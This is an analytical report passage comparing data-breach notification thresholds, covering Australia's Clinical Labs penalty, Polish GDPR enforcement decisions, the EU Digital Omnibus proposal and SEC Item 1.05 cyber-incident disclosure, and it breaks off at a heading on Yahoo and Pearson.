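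Australia's "likely" sounds stricter than Canada's "real risk". If the clinic patient with a violent former partner had a one in fifty chance of being harmed, there would be a good case that the risk was real in Canada, but it would be harder to show that serious harm was likely in Australia. But the Australian test covers harm to "any" of the individuals affected, so a large breach could meet it even if most of them were safe.

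The Act lists relevant matters, including the kind and sensitivity of the information, any security measures and the chance of someone defeating them, who has obtained or could obtain the information, and the nature of the harm. It also exempts a breach from reporting if the organisation acts before anyone suffers serious harm, and a reasonable person would conclude that serious harm is no longer likely as a result. The clinic could rely on this exception if it quickly reached the recipient, who then deleted the file without reading it.

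An organisation that has reasonable grounds to suspect an eligible breach must carry out a "reasonable and expeditious assessment" and take all reasonable steps to finish it within 30 days. Once it is aware of reasonable grounds to believe that an eligible breach has happened, it must give the Information Commissioner a statement as soon as practicable. The duty to assess prevents an organisation from avoiding the duty to notify by not investigating.

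### What Clinical Labs concluded about Medlab

Australian Clinical Labs is one of Australia's largest private hospital pathology businesses. In December 2021 it bought the assets of Medlab, whose services included prenatal genetic testing, fertility assessments and tests for sexually transmitted infections. Medlab's systems held health, contact and payment information on more than 223,000 people. The files were unencrypted, the network server ran a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported, and the firewalls deleted their logs after an hour.

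On or shortly before 25 February 2022, a criminal group called Quantum broke into these systems and installed ransomware. In a ransom note, the group threatened to post Medlab's data within 48 hours. Clinical Labs called in StickmanCyber, an outside security firm. About nine hours later, StickmanCyber described the threat as "merely a scare tactic" and suggested that the company prepare a statement that no data had been lost.

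StickmanCyber last searched the dark web on 1 March and delivered its report the next day, after 44.5 hours of work. On 15 March it sent Clinical Labs a link to the regulator's website and wrote that it "would have to say" the attack had harmed nobody. By 21 March Clinical Labs had decided that the breach was not reportable.

Four days later the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, warned Clinical Labs that Medlab might have been the victim of a ransomware attack and reminded the company that it might have to notify. Clinical Labs replied the same day that it did not believe the attackers had taken any data, and its chief information officer soon told the board much the same.

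On 16 June the agency wrote again, because Quantum had published 86 gigabytes of Medlab's data on the dark web. That afternoon the company's head of technical services accepted that the data contained personal information and complete credit card details, and that Clinical Labs probably had to notify. The company had lawyers review the files, informed the commissioner on 10 July, and made a public announcement in late October.

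### How the court judged the assessment

The Clinical Labs case was the first civil penalty case under Australia's Privacy Act, which courts had rarely interpreted in its 37 years, according to MinterEllison's *Landmark decision*. Clinical Labs admitted the contraventions and agreed the penalty with the commissioner, so Justice Halley had to decide only whether the agreed facts supported the outcome. The judgment is therefore a limited guide to contested cases.

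Halley held that by 2 March the company knew enough for a reasonable person to suspect an eligible breach, whatever StickmanCyber had advised. The 30 days ran from that date. The assessment that followed was inadequate because StickmanCyber:

- monitored only 3 of at least 127 affected computers;
- did not look into Quantum's usual methods to see whether it was likely to have stolen data;
- reviewed a single firewall log, about four hours after someone first downloaded the ransom demand;
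- made only a limited check on whether the attackers still had access.

The firewalls kept only an hour of activity, so that log probably held nothing about the break-in itself. Clinical Labs had found no sign of theft, but the investigation had been very limited. Halley found that the company knew this, and that relying on the investigation alone was therefore unreasonable.

The notice was also late. A statement to the commissioner only needs to identify the organisation, describe the breach and the kinds of information involved, and recommend what people should do. The company admitted that it could have sent one within two or three days of 16 June, but it took 24 days. Halley treated the delay as serious, partly because it held up the commissioner's monitoring of how the company notified patients.

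The total penalty of A$5.8 million covers three failures.

| Failure | Penalty | Maximum available |
|---|---|---|
| Poor security | A$4.2 million | A$495 billion |
| Poor assessment | A$0.8 million | A$2.2 million |
| Late notice | A$0.8 million | A$2.2 million |

The first maximum is so large because the court counted a separate contravention for each of the 223,000 people, but only one each for the poor assessment and the late notice. The penalties for the two reporting failures totalled A$1.6 million, less than 1% of the company's net profit that year. Halley thought the seriousness of the conduct alone would suggest that A$5.8 million was too low, but gave weight to the company's cooperation, its admissions and the absence of deliberate wrongdoing. Parliament has since raised the maximum to A$50 million or more for each contravention, according to the OAIC, the commissioner's office.

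### Being wrong and failing to look

Clinical Labs wrongly concluded in March 2022 that the breach was not reportable, but Halley did not penalise it for that conclusion. The duty to notify began only on 16 June, when the company had clear grounds to believe that the data had been leaked. If that had been its only duty, it would probably not have been penalised for failing to report in the three months before then. The duty to assess the breach covered much of that period, since a proper assessment should have ended by 1 April, 100 days before the company reported.

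A poor assessment is also easier to prove than a wrong conclusion. Alberta's commissioner and Uber could argue about whether riders faced a real risk because the answer depended on a prediction, but no prediction is needed to see that a firm should examine more than 3 of 127 computers. The rule is also fairer to firms, because a firm that investigates thoroughly and still misses the theft has done what the law requires.

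The weakness of such a rule is that a firm can commission a long report to support a decision it has already made. Halley made this harder by refusing to let Clinical Labs rely on its contractor, but the reasoning depended on the company knowing how little the contractor had done. A firm that asked fewer questions might try to argue that it had relied on expert advice in good faith.

The judgment also leaves doubt about whether a firm can be penalised for barely investigating a suspected breach that proves harmless. The Act requires an assessment whenever there are reasonable grounds to suspect that an eligible breach may have happened. Halley, however, wrote that a firm can break the assessment duty only if an eligible breach did happen. On that reading, the firm would face no penalty for its poor assessment. The Medlab data was already on the dark web, so neither side had any reason to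 contest the point.

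## How does European law separate a risk from a high risk?

Under the GDPR, a firm must tell the data protection regulator about a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Firms assess the risk themselves, and several Polish banks and insurers have gone to court after the Polish regulator rejected their assessments. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring firms to tell the regulator only about high-risk breaches.

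### Two duties and a record

Under Article 33, a firm has 72 hours, "where feasible", to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach, and must explain any longer delay (GDPR.eu's *Art. 33 GDPR Notification of a personal data breach*). It can notify before it finishes investigating and send the details in stages. Article 34 requires the firm to tell the people affected about a high-risk breach "without undue delay", with no fixed number of hours. A firm that took adequate protective measures before the breach, or dealt with the danger afterwards, doesn't have to tell them. Firms must record every breach, including those they don't report, in enough detail for the regulator to check their decisions. The fine for breaking either notification duty can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

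Article 33 works like the HIPAA presumption, so a firm that can't tell how risky a breach is has to report it. Article 34 applies only where the risk is high, so a firm in doubt has more leeway not to notify. How much leeway it has depends partly on which language version of the law it reads. The English text of Article 34 covers breaches "likely to result in a high risk", while the Polish text covers those that "may" cause one, although all the language versions are supposed to have the same effect.

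The 72 hours run from the moment the firm knows about the breach, however it rates the risk. At Toyota Bank Polska, an employee posted one customer's loan contract to another customer. The bank said it established the breach on 31 March 2021, but it didn't report it until 7 September 2022. It explained that it had rated the risk as low and had changed its method after hearing from the Polish regulator, UODO. In decision *DKN.5131.28.2023*, UODO treated the report as almost a year and a half late despite the bank's mistaken assessment.

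Contractors make it harder to say when a firm became aware of a breach. Article 33 requires a contractor that handles a firm's data to report breaches to the firm without undue delay, but again sets no limit in hours. In one Polish case, a contractor mailed a signed contract to the wrong customer in July 2020, and the firm learned of it in November from a letter by the affected customer's lawyer.

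### Which facts change the level of risk?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has tried to make these assessments more predictable. Its 2021 guidelines, which JD Supra calls "(somewhat) helpful", analyse 18 invented breaches. Polish decisions rely more on another set, Guidelines 9/2022, and especially on its idea of a trusted recipient. If a firm accidentally sends data to the wrong department, or to a supplier it regularly uses, it may know the recipient well enough to expect them to return the data and not misuse it. The firm can treat this as lowering the risk in its assessment.

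The same guidelines give information about someone's health or family situation as an example of data whose exposure can create a high risk. Applied to the clinic that emailed out 600 patients' names and appointment dates, these two ideas could lead to any of the three outcomes:

- If the recipient is the company that prints the clinic's letters every month, and it promptly deletes the file, the clinic can make a reasonable case for recording the breach and telling nobody.
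- If the recipient is a company the clinic has never dealt with, the clinic loses that argument and should tell the regulator.
- If the clinic treats addiction, the file reveals something about each patient's health, and the clinic should probably write to the patients too.

### Can a firm trust the wrong recipient?

Firms in the Polish cases most often argue that the person who received the data by mistake is honest. In 2020 an agent of the insurer Warta emailed a policy to a wrong address that the customer had supplied. The policy contained two people's names, home addresses and national identity numbers. Warta asked the recipient to delete the email and decided that it didn't need to report anything. According to EFDPO's *Polish DPA & WARTA* (2021), the regulator answered that the request didn't guarantee deletion and that the recipient could already have made a copy. It also held that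 a firm that emails customers must expect some to give wrong addresses. It fined Warta 85,588 złoty, about €20,000. Gęborek (2021), a lawyer, notes that the fine was not especially high, but that the breach involved only two people.

Toyota Bank had a better case for not reporting its breach. The breach affected one person, and the recipient, another customer, had reported the mistake and helped the bank quickly recover the contract. The bank had also followed guidance on severity from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and had written to the affected customer. The regulator replied that on this reasoning a bank could send any customer's papers to any other customer and call it harmless. Knowing a customer's name and address doesn't tell a bank how that customer will treat someone else's data. The letter to the affected customer didn't replace a report either, because without one the regulator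 couldn't check whether the letter told her enough. The regulator fined the bank 78,575 złoty.

The regulator's reasoning may be too hard to rebut, because a firm can never prove that a stranger made no copy. Almost every misdirected letter containing useful data therefore becomes reportable. That may be acceptable when the only consequence is a short report to a regulator, but the lack of proof is a weaker basis for calling the risk high.

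mBank, one of Poland's largest banks, had a recipient that looked more trustworthy than a private customer. In June 2022 a contractor's employee sent mBank customers' documents to another financial institution, which returned them in an opened envelope. The documents included identity numbers, earnings, bank account numbers and mothers' family names. mBank reported the breach to the regulator, which told it to inform the customers as well. The bank refused, arguing that the other institution was also bound by banking secrecy, that the two firms worked together, and that its staff had confirmed they kept no copies.

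UODO's *Fine for mBank for failure to inform data breach victims* (2024) says that whether a recipient is trusted depends on a lasting relationship through which the sender knows the recipient's procedures and history. The recipient's status and legal duties do not make it trusted, though HHS does give weight to legal duties. UODO fined mBank 4.05 million złoty, far more than the other fines but only about 1% of the 337 million it could have imposed.

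Santander Bank Polska made a similar argument about a former employee whose access to a social insurance platform it had not cancelled. The platform held colleagues' identity numbers, addresses and sick leave records, and the former employee logged in five times over eight months. Santander told the regulator about this "as a precaution", but said that the former employee was a trusted recipient and that the risk was not high. It gave staff only a general reminder about data protection on its internal network. The reminder did not mention the incident, and people who had left the bank could not see it.

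The regulator fined Santander 545,748 złoty, and Poland's Supreme Administrative Court dismissed the bank's final appeal on 6 March 2026. According to UODO's *The Supreme Administrative Court fully upheld the decision of the President* (2026), the court reasoned that the former employee had been able to see the data, and that it did not matter whether they had read it. Under HIPAA, by contrast, evidence that nobody viewed the data can help an organisation avoid notifying.

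### Is a name and an identity number enough?

Most of these breaches exposed a PESEL number, Poland's eleven-digit national ID number, which includes the person's date of birth. Polish judges have disagreed about whether leaking someone's name and PESEL number creates a high risk or merely a risk.

The administrative court in Warsaw took the milder view in June 2024, in the case of the contract that went to the wrong customer (Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Warszawie's *II SA/Wa 219/24* (2024)). The recipient had passed the contract to the right customer and promised, in a recorded call, that they had kept no copy. The company, unnamed in the published judgment, called the recipient an "honest finder" and did not report the breach. The judges agreed with the regulator that it should have, because a stranger had read the data and their good behaviour afterwards did not mean there had never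 been a risk.

But the judges quashed the whole decision, including a fine of 282,960 złoty, because the regulator had not shown that the risk was high. The regulator had said that a fraudster could use the data to take out a loan, but in its main example the fraudsters had also used an identity card number. It cited thousands of attempted loan frauds a year, but could not say how many had succeeded with only a name and a PESEL number. The company added that public registers, such as the register of companies, already contain such data. The judges sent the case back for the regulator to justify its view properly.

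The same court had earlier reasoned in much the same way about ERGO Hestia, an insurer that emailed one person's insurance offer to the wrong recipient. The regulator appealed that ruling and won. According to UODO's *When Must Individuals Be Comunicate of a Data Breach?* (2025), the Supreme Administrative Court held that a firm must consider both how badly a breach could hurt someone and how likely that is. If the potential harm is serious and the probability is "not low", the risk can be high. The judges had no doubt that a PESEL number combined with a name and other personal details met this test, and they sent the case back to the Warsaw court.

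That approach is sound for rare but severe harm, such as a violent former partner finding a patient. There is less evidence for applying it to PESEL numbers. The Supreme Administrative Court treated it as common knowledge that criminals use these numbers for identity theft, and did not really answer the Warsaw judges' question about whether a name and a number are sufficient. The practical result resembles California's list of data types. A Polish firm that leaks a PESEL number with a name should expect to notify the person, whatever it thinks of the recipient, which at least makes the outcome predictable.

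At least one firm has won in court. Thieves stole Santander documents in 2018 and dumped them by some rubbish bins. According to DataGuidance, the bank established that none were missing, and the person who found them took them straight to the police and reported making no copies. The regulator fined Santander 1.44 million złoty for notifying neither it nor the people affected. The Warsaw court sided with the bank, and the regulator appealed, according to UODO's *Podsumowanie miesiąca czerwiec 2025 r* (2025).

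### A medium risk is still a risk

A courier lost a package containing the names, national identification (PESEL) numbers and account numbers of Bank Millennium customers. The bank rated the risk to them as "medium" and told neither the customers nor the regulator. It later lost in court partly because of that rating. Article 33 of the GDPR exempts a firm from notifying the regulator only if a risk is unlikely, and the Warsaw court pointed out that a "medium" rating meant the bank should at least have notified the regulator. On appeal, the bank argued that the courier was responsible for the data while carrying it. The Supreme Administrative Court rejected that argument and upheld a fine of more than 350,000 złoty, according to UODO's *The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the arguments of the President* (2025).

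The GDPR has no category of risks that are real but too small to report to the regulator. Many firms' risk scales have a middle grade, which makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that only the top grade requires action.

The Polish regulator, UODO, goes further and leaves almost no room for the exemption. In October 2025 it fined a bailiff nearly 21,000 złoty for sending a notice about one person's wages to someone else and not reporting the breach to anyone. The bailiff argued that a risk was unlikely because this was one error among thousands of letters and the recipient had taken data protection seriously. UODO's *Failure to notify a personal data breach without undue delay* (2025) says that a firm relying on the exemption must show that the breach will have no effect at all. This is stricter than the ordinary meaning of "unlikely", but UODO defends it by describing the English word as close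 to "almost impossible". The Supreme Administrative Court's wording in the ERGO Hestia case is less strict, requiring only a low probability that a risk exists.

The regulator had a simpler argument against the bailiff, who had not analysed the risk before deciding not to report and gave reasons only when the regulator asked. As with Clinical Labs in Australia, it was easier to prove that the assessment was missing than that a prediction was wrong.

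When a firm reports nothing, the regulator depends on someone else to complain, as these five cases show.

| Firm | What went astray | How the regulator found out | Fine (złoty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warta | Emailed insurance policy | The wrong recipient | 85,588 |
| Toyota Bank | Loan contract | The affected customer's complaint | 78,575 |
| Unnamed company | Signed contract | A court hearing the customer's lawsuit | 282,960, later quashed |
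| Bank Millennium | Package lost by a courier | A complaint | Over 350,000 |
| Bailiff | Notice about wages | The wrong recipient | Nearly 21,000 |

Misdirected letters are unusually easy to discover in this way because the unintended recipient has the evidence and may report it to the regulator, which a hacker who copies a database will rarely do. The table is therefore weak evidence of how often firms wrongly fail to report more serious breaches.

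### Do European firms report too much?

Complaints of over-notification in Europe have two possible explanations. The threshold may be so low that the law requires firms to report trivial incidents, or firms may report incidents below the threshold because they fear a fine. Raising the threshold would help in the first case, while clearer guidance or a more tolerant regulator would help in the second.

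Polish firms reported over 14,000 breaches in 2023 and over 22,000 in 2025, according to an interview with the head of the regulator, Mirosław Wróblewski (Witowski, in *Dwa lata walki o świadomość ochrony danych*). The text of Article 33 did not change in those years, so a low statutory threshold can't explain the rise by itself. Wróblewski attributes the rise to general market conditions and the regulator's clear interpretation of the GDPR. An increase in hacking could also account for some of it.

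The individual cases suggest that enforcement affects how firms assess and report breaches. Toyota Bank changed its assessment method once it learned what the regulator expected, and Santander reported a breach that it did not think the law covered. The regulator encouraged this caution in its Bank Millennium decision, which repeated European advice that a firm in doubt should report even if this "could prove excessive", according to KG Legal's *Important decision of the President of the Personal Data Protection Office*. Following the advice takes a little staff time, but a firm that ignores it can pay a large fine over a single letter. The chance of being caught has probably grown, because complaints to the regulator rose from just under 7,000 to almost 13,000 over the same two years.

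Fear of penalties does not fully explain this. If the regulator and the courts say that a misdirected contract is reportable, a firm that reports one is obeying the law as they read it. The strict reading of "unlikely" has lowered the reporting threshold in practice, and the fines have made firms take notice. This does not show that the additional reports were useless. To show that, the regulator would have to publish how many of the 22,000 reports described breaches with no real risk, as Alberta's commissioner has done.

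### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission's proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity. A firm would have to notify the regulator only if a breach is "likely to result in a high risk", and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72 (LexBlog, 2025). The EDPB would prepare a common reporting template. Firms would send reports under several EU laws through a single entry point run by ENISA.

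The Commission wants to cut compliance costs and paperwork without lowering protection. In breach reporting, it aims to concentrate on higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The longer deadline is probably the less important change. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), welcomes it but expects it to make "very little difference" to most companies, because first reports will still be brief, with details following later.

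The higher threshold would matter much more, because the regulator would lose the chance to correct a firm's assessment. mBank and Santander told the regulator about breaches that they did not consider high-risk. The regulator disagreed and told them to inform the people affected. Under the proposal, a bank that made the same assessment would not have to tell anyone. A firm that can't work out how serious a breach is must report it today, but under the new wording it could argue that it need not report because it had not found a high risk.

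Many member states have complained that the Commission published no impact assessment for the package, particularly for the changes to the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026). This is a serious gap because the case for a higher threshold depends on how many low-risk reports regulators receive and whether they learn anything from them. Several governments also opposed the single European entry point, partly on security grounds, and by May 2026 the Council's draft had replaced it with national ones. The digital rights group EDRi wants lawmakers to reject the whole package (*The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

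Firms must meet the 72-hour deadline and apply the lower threshold until the Council of the EU and the European Parliament adopt a final text. In the summer, the proposal was still before a parliamentary committee, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced, and negotiations with the Parliament come next. EU leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026.

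The Commission could reduce the paperwork and lose less information by having firms report once a year the breaches they rate as a risk but not a high risk, as American hospitals do with small breaches. Regulators could then check a sample of those ratings, but a yearly report would often arrive too late to warn people whose risk the firm had underestimated.

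## When is a cyber incident "material" to investors, and how often do companies say so?

European and Canadian firms have to judge how a breach could affect the people whose data leaked. A company listed on a US stock exchange must also judge whether a cyber incident is material, meaning that it matters to investors. If it decides the incident is material, it has four business days to disclose it. Fewer than 50 companies disclosed an incident under this rule in its first two and a half years. Since mid-2024, more have used a voluntary route that lets them disclose an incident without deciding whether it is material.

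### The "total mix" of information

The US Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute about what a company had to tell its shareholders before a vote. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) quotes the definition, under which a missing fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable investor would see it as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". The Court rejected a looser test that covered anything an investor might consider important, because it feared that companies worried about liability would bury shareholders in trivial detail. Much the same worry led legislators to put harm thresholds in breach notification laws.

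The total mix includes what investors already know. If everyone can see that a hotel chain's booking system is down, announcing the outage adds little, but disclosing that the attackers also copied guests' passport numbers might add a lot.

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with when an event that may never happen is material to investors. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied holding merger talks that were under way. The Court held that whether such talks are material depends on how probable the merger is and how much it would matter to the company. A cyber incident raises the same problem, because in the first days a company often knows only that something very costly may have happened.

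### A numerical example

Suppose a listed company that runs clinics makes a yearly profit of $50 million. An intruder has gained access to the server that holds its patients' records. Investigators put the chance that the intruder copied them at 10%, and the company expects that a theft would cost it $200 million in lawsuits and lost business. The expected loss is therefore $20 million, or 40% of a year's profit. A reasonable investor would probably want to know about that, even though the theft probably didn't happen. The same intrusion will almost certainly cost the company $1 million in new equipment, but few investors would care about that.

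Two weeks later, the investigators find logs that lower the estimated chance of theft to 1%. The weighted loss falls to $2 million, and the case for calling the incident material becomes much weaker. A company that waits for better evidence may therefore have an honest reason to disclose nothing. But if the logs had made theft look more likely, investors would have traded for two weeks without knowing about a serious risk.

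Courts don't require this multiplication or set a percentage above which a loss is material. In *Basic* the Court rejected a rule that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on the main terms, because a test that depends on a single fact will always cover too much or too little. A percentage test has the same flaw. A 5% rule would give different answers depending on the base, since the $20 million in the example is 2% of the company's market value, 2.5% of revenue and 40% of profit. It would also miss incidents that cost little but change how investors see the company, such as a hack showing that its public assurances about security were false. Vaquill's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure (Item 1.05 8-K)*, a guide for company lawyers, warns that an attack costing under 1% of revenue can be material if it takes a customer platform offline for a week.

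Because the materiality standard is flexible, two careful companies can reach opposite conclusions about the same facts. HHS had the same complaint about its old harm test.

### What Item 1.05 requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, had long told them that their existing duties covered cyber incidents. Its staff issued guidance in 2011 and the Commission issued its own in 2018, according to Gerding (2023), who then headed the SEC division that reviews company filings. The SEC adopted a specific rule in July 2023, partly because it thought "companies may be underreporting cybersecurity incidents" (quoted in Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements*).

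The rule added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events between regular reports. It has applied to larger companies since 18 December 2023, and smaller ones had another 180 days. A company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact or reasonably likely material impact. If it doesn't yet have some of this information, it must file an amendment within four business days of getting it.

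A company must make its first filing within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. Vaquill reads this as days, not weeks, but the rule gives no number, unlike Australia's 30-day target for assessing a breach. A deadline that ran from discovery could force companies to announce incidents they don't yet understand. But under the SEC's rule, a regulator who wants to penalise a slow decision must show that the delay was unreasonable.

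According to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the first year of filings, SEC staff also expect companies to look beyond their accounts and weigh harm to their reputation, competitiveness and relationships with customers and suppliers, as well as the chance of lawsuits or official investigations. Paying a ransom doesn't end the duty to assess the incident, and the size of the payment can count towards materiality. Companies must also consider related incidents together, even if each is immaterial alone. Alston & Bird give the example of one attacker making a series of small attacks on the same company.

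A company can delay disclosure if the US Attorney General finds that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC so in writing. Some telecommunications companies that must follow other breach rules have a separate exception. A company cannot delay disclosure because its investigation is unfinished. Peirce (2023), a commissioner who voted against the rule, called the Attorney General exception too narrow. About a year after the rule took effect, only one company had disclosed asking for a delay, according to Kimpel in *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting*.

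### Seventeen companies, two material incidents

At first, companies used Item 1.05 in a way the SEC had not intended. Weil, another law firm, found that 17 companies had filed under it by 21 May 2024, but only two had said that their incident was material or would have a material impact. The other 15 had not said so, even though the item is titled "Material Cybersecurity Incidents". Jenner & Block's *The SEC's Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* says that some probably wanted to avoid later criticism that they had played down an incident that turned out to be serious.

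That day Gerding asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material. For incidents that were immaterial or that companies had not finished assessing, he suggested another part of the form, such as Item 8.01 ("other events"), which is voluntary and has no deadline. Gerding (2024) welcomed voluntary disclosures but worried that putting them under Item 1.05 would confuse investors and make material incidents harder to notice. A company that later found its incident material would still have four business days to file under Item 1.05.

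His statement was not a rule, but companies followed it. Debevoise's figures cover the period up to the end of 2024.

| | Before the statement | After the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Companies filing under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, companies that reported a material impact at once | 2 | 5 |
| Companies filing under Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |

The statement made Item 1.05 a clearer signal, since the share of filers that reported a material impact at once rose from about one in eight to more than half. It doesn't seem to have discouraged disclosure, since companies made four or five filings a month under the two items combined before the statement and about five a month after it.

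SEC staff also sent 14 letters in about two months to companies that had used Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found to be material. One went to AT&T after hackers stole call and text records for nearly all its customers. AT&T had filed under Item 1.05 while saying it had not determined whether the incident was likely to materially affect its finances. It argued that an incident could be material without having any material impact to disclose, but the staff disagreed.

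AT&T's argument was a reasonable reading of *TSC*. Investors might well want to know that a company has lost the records of nearly all its customers, even if it expects no lasting cost. If an incident belongs under Item 1.05 only when the company can name a material impact, companies that are unsure have more reason to use Item 8.01, which doesn't require them to describe any impact.

### The count in May 2026

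In its 21 May 2026 update, Debevoise counted 29 companies that had filed under the mandatory Item 1.05, 50 that had filed under the voluntary Item 8.01, and five that had used both, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). Vaquill gives the same figures and adds that all five filed under Item 8.01 first. So one in ten of the companies that filed under Item 8.01 later reported the incident under Item 1.05.

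The figure of 29 probably covers only the two years after Gerding's statement, although ComplianceHub.Wiki says that the count begins in December 2023. Debevoise had already counted 26 companies under Item 1.05 by February 2025, and a data vendor's list, edgar.tools' *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, shows about 30 companies that first used the item in those two years. Adding the 17 earlier companies gives a total of about 46. The vendor counts 48 companies, and the 71 incidents it advertises up to June 2026 include many amendments to earlier filings.

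Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found a similar pattern in a separate count that began in April 2024, with 26 companies filing under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05.

A company may move an incident from Item 8.01 to Item 1.05 without expecting to lose much money. Debevoise described the first three companies to make the move. One said that the incident was reasonably likely to have a material impact on its results, and later confirmed that it had. Another reported a material impact on its operations but not on its overall finances. The third reported no material financial impact, but listed other risks, including lawsuits and changes in customer behaviour.

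Investors can't tell why the 45 other companies stayed with Item 8.01, because a company doesn't have to announce that it found an incident immaterial. Some must have finished their assessment and reached that conclusion. Others may still have been investigating in May 2026, or may have stopped without reaching a conclusion.

### What share prices show

If companies use Item 1.05 for incidents that matter to investors, their share prices should usually fall when they file. Block tested this with 54 filings that 36 companies had made by 12 November 2025, comparing the closing price on the day before each filing with the price five trading days after it.

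The average change was a fall of 3.07%. If filings had no effect on average, a fall that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Almost all of the fall came from companies worth less than $2 billion, which fell by an average of 7.49%, while larger ones rose by 0.43%. Block found no significant difference between technology companies and others.

The study has several weaknesses:

- Block did not adjust for movements in the whole market. Sensata, a maker of industrial sensors, disclosed a ransomware attack on 9 April 2025, the day US shares jumped because President Trump had paused many new tariffs. Its shares were up 8.4% five trading days later, according to edgar.tools, which says little about how investors saw the attack.
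- He seems to have counted amendments as new incidents. He lists three companies with three incidents each, but edgar.tools shows one original filing and two amendments for each of them. Up to a third of his 54 events could be updates to old news.
- He sorted companies by their market value when he collected the data, not when they filed. A company whose shares had collapsed since its filing could therefore count as small, which would exaggerate the difference between small and large companies.
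- The small group contains only 24 filings, so a single extreme case can change the result. The shares of Zoomcar, a car-sharing company, fell by 55.6% after its filing in June 2025, according to edgar.tools. A fall of that size would lower the group's average by more than two percentage points.

The difference between small and large companies is still plausible, because an attack that stops production for a week can take a larger share of a small company's annual revenue. The type of business also matters, because a security company's customers have a particular reason to leave if someone breaks into it. Edgar.tools shows that shares in F5, which sells network security products, fell by 13.2% after it disclosed a breach in October 2025, while AT&T's rose by 1.4% after it disclosed the theft of its customers' records.

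The market hardly reacted to the theft of AT&T call records, although such records can reveal a great deal about a person's life. Materiality to investors is therefore a poor substitute for a harm threshold.

### Why do so few companies report a material incident?

One explanation is that few incidents are material. Large companies deal with attacks all the time, and most attacks don't change what the business is worth. Block's results for larger companies and the small share of voluntary filings that companies later moved to Item 1.05 both fit this explanation. But the number of filings still looks low, and Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) notes that there were far fewer than the rise in ransomware and other attacks would have suggested.

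Companies may also put off deciding whether an incident is material so that the four-day deadline never starts. ComplianceHub.Wiki raises the concern that some use Item 8.01 as a "safe harbor", disclosing enough about an incident to look open without settling whether it is material.

The speed of the early filings is weak evidence against this. The 26 companies in Debevoise's first review filed under Item 1.05 a median of 4.5 business days after detecting the incident, and nearly half filed within four, so most didn't spend months deliberating. But the figures leave out every company that deliberated and never filed, and any avoidance would be found among those companies.

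It is also possible that the voluntary route works as Gerding hoped. Companies can warn investors early without conceding that an incident is material, then file again if it turns out to be serious. Investors have learned of dozens of incidents this way that companies might never have disclosed under Item 1.05. AI incident laws could copy this feature, since a developer may report sooner if reporting doesn't mean admitting that it has crossed a threshold. The drawback is that companies can choose when to file under Item 8.01 and how much to say.

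The voluntary filings are weak evidence of avoidance, because a company that wanted to hide an incident would not have announced it. If avoidance is common, it is probably more common among companies that filed nothing, and the filing counts can't show how many of those should have disclosed an incident. Unlike Canada's privacy law, Item 1.05 doesn't require companies to keep a record of incidents they don't report. Vaquill advises them to write down their reasoning anyway, in case someone challenges it later.

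### The petition to repeal the rule

In May 2025 banking groups asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, according to the website uinat.pages.dev. Two commissioners had already opposed the rule. Peirce objected in 2023 that it took too little account of other laws on reporting cyber incidents, and Mark Uyeda also voted against it. In October 2024 they jointly questioned whether disclosures under Item 1.05 were effective, Debevoise reports.

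The early filings partly support that criticism, since 15 of the first 17 companies did not tell investors that anything material had happened. But the problem shrank considerably after Gerding's statement, even though the rule did not change.

The SEC has since begun to cut back what companies must disclose. In January 2026 its chair, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of disclosure rules that he thought made companies disclose immaterial details, according to Debevoise (2026). The SEC's November 2026 proposal would limit disclosures about executive pay, Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* reports. Item 1.05 was still in force in early December, when Everything-PR's *Data Breach Disclosure Tracker* (2026) described the four-day deadline as current.

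If the SEC repealed the item, companies would still be liable for misleading investors about an incident, but they would no longer have to disclose a material one within four days. They might also make fewer voluntary filings. ComplianceHub.Wiki points out that an early filing under Item 8.01 protects a company against the charge that it disclosed a material incident too late. Without a deadline, companies would have less need for that protection.

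## What happens when a company's judgment of materiality is challenged?

When a company decides that a cyber incident was immaterial, the SEC can challenge that decision in an enforcement case, and shareholders who overpaid for their shares can sue for their losses. Neither can usually win just by showing that the company misjudged the incident, because securities fraud law doesn't require companies to announce every material fact. They must also show that the company told investors something misleading in the meantime. Item 1.05 added a direct duty to disclose in 2023, but the cases below all concern earlier incidents.

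The SEC and shareholders have relied on three charges:

- The company described a breach as something that might happen when it knew that one already had.
- The company disclosed the incident but made it sound less serious than it knew it to be.
- The company had no reliable way to bring incidents to the people who decide what investors hear. Securities lawyers call this a failure of disclosure controls.

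### Yahoo and Pearson

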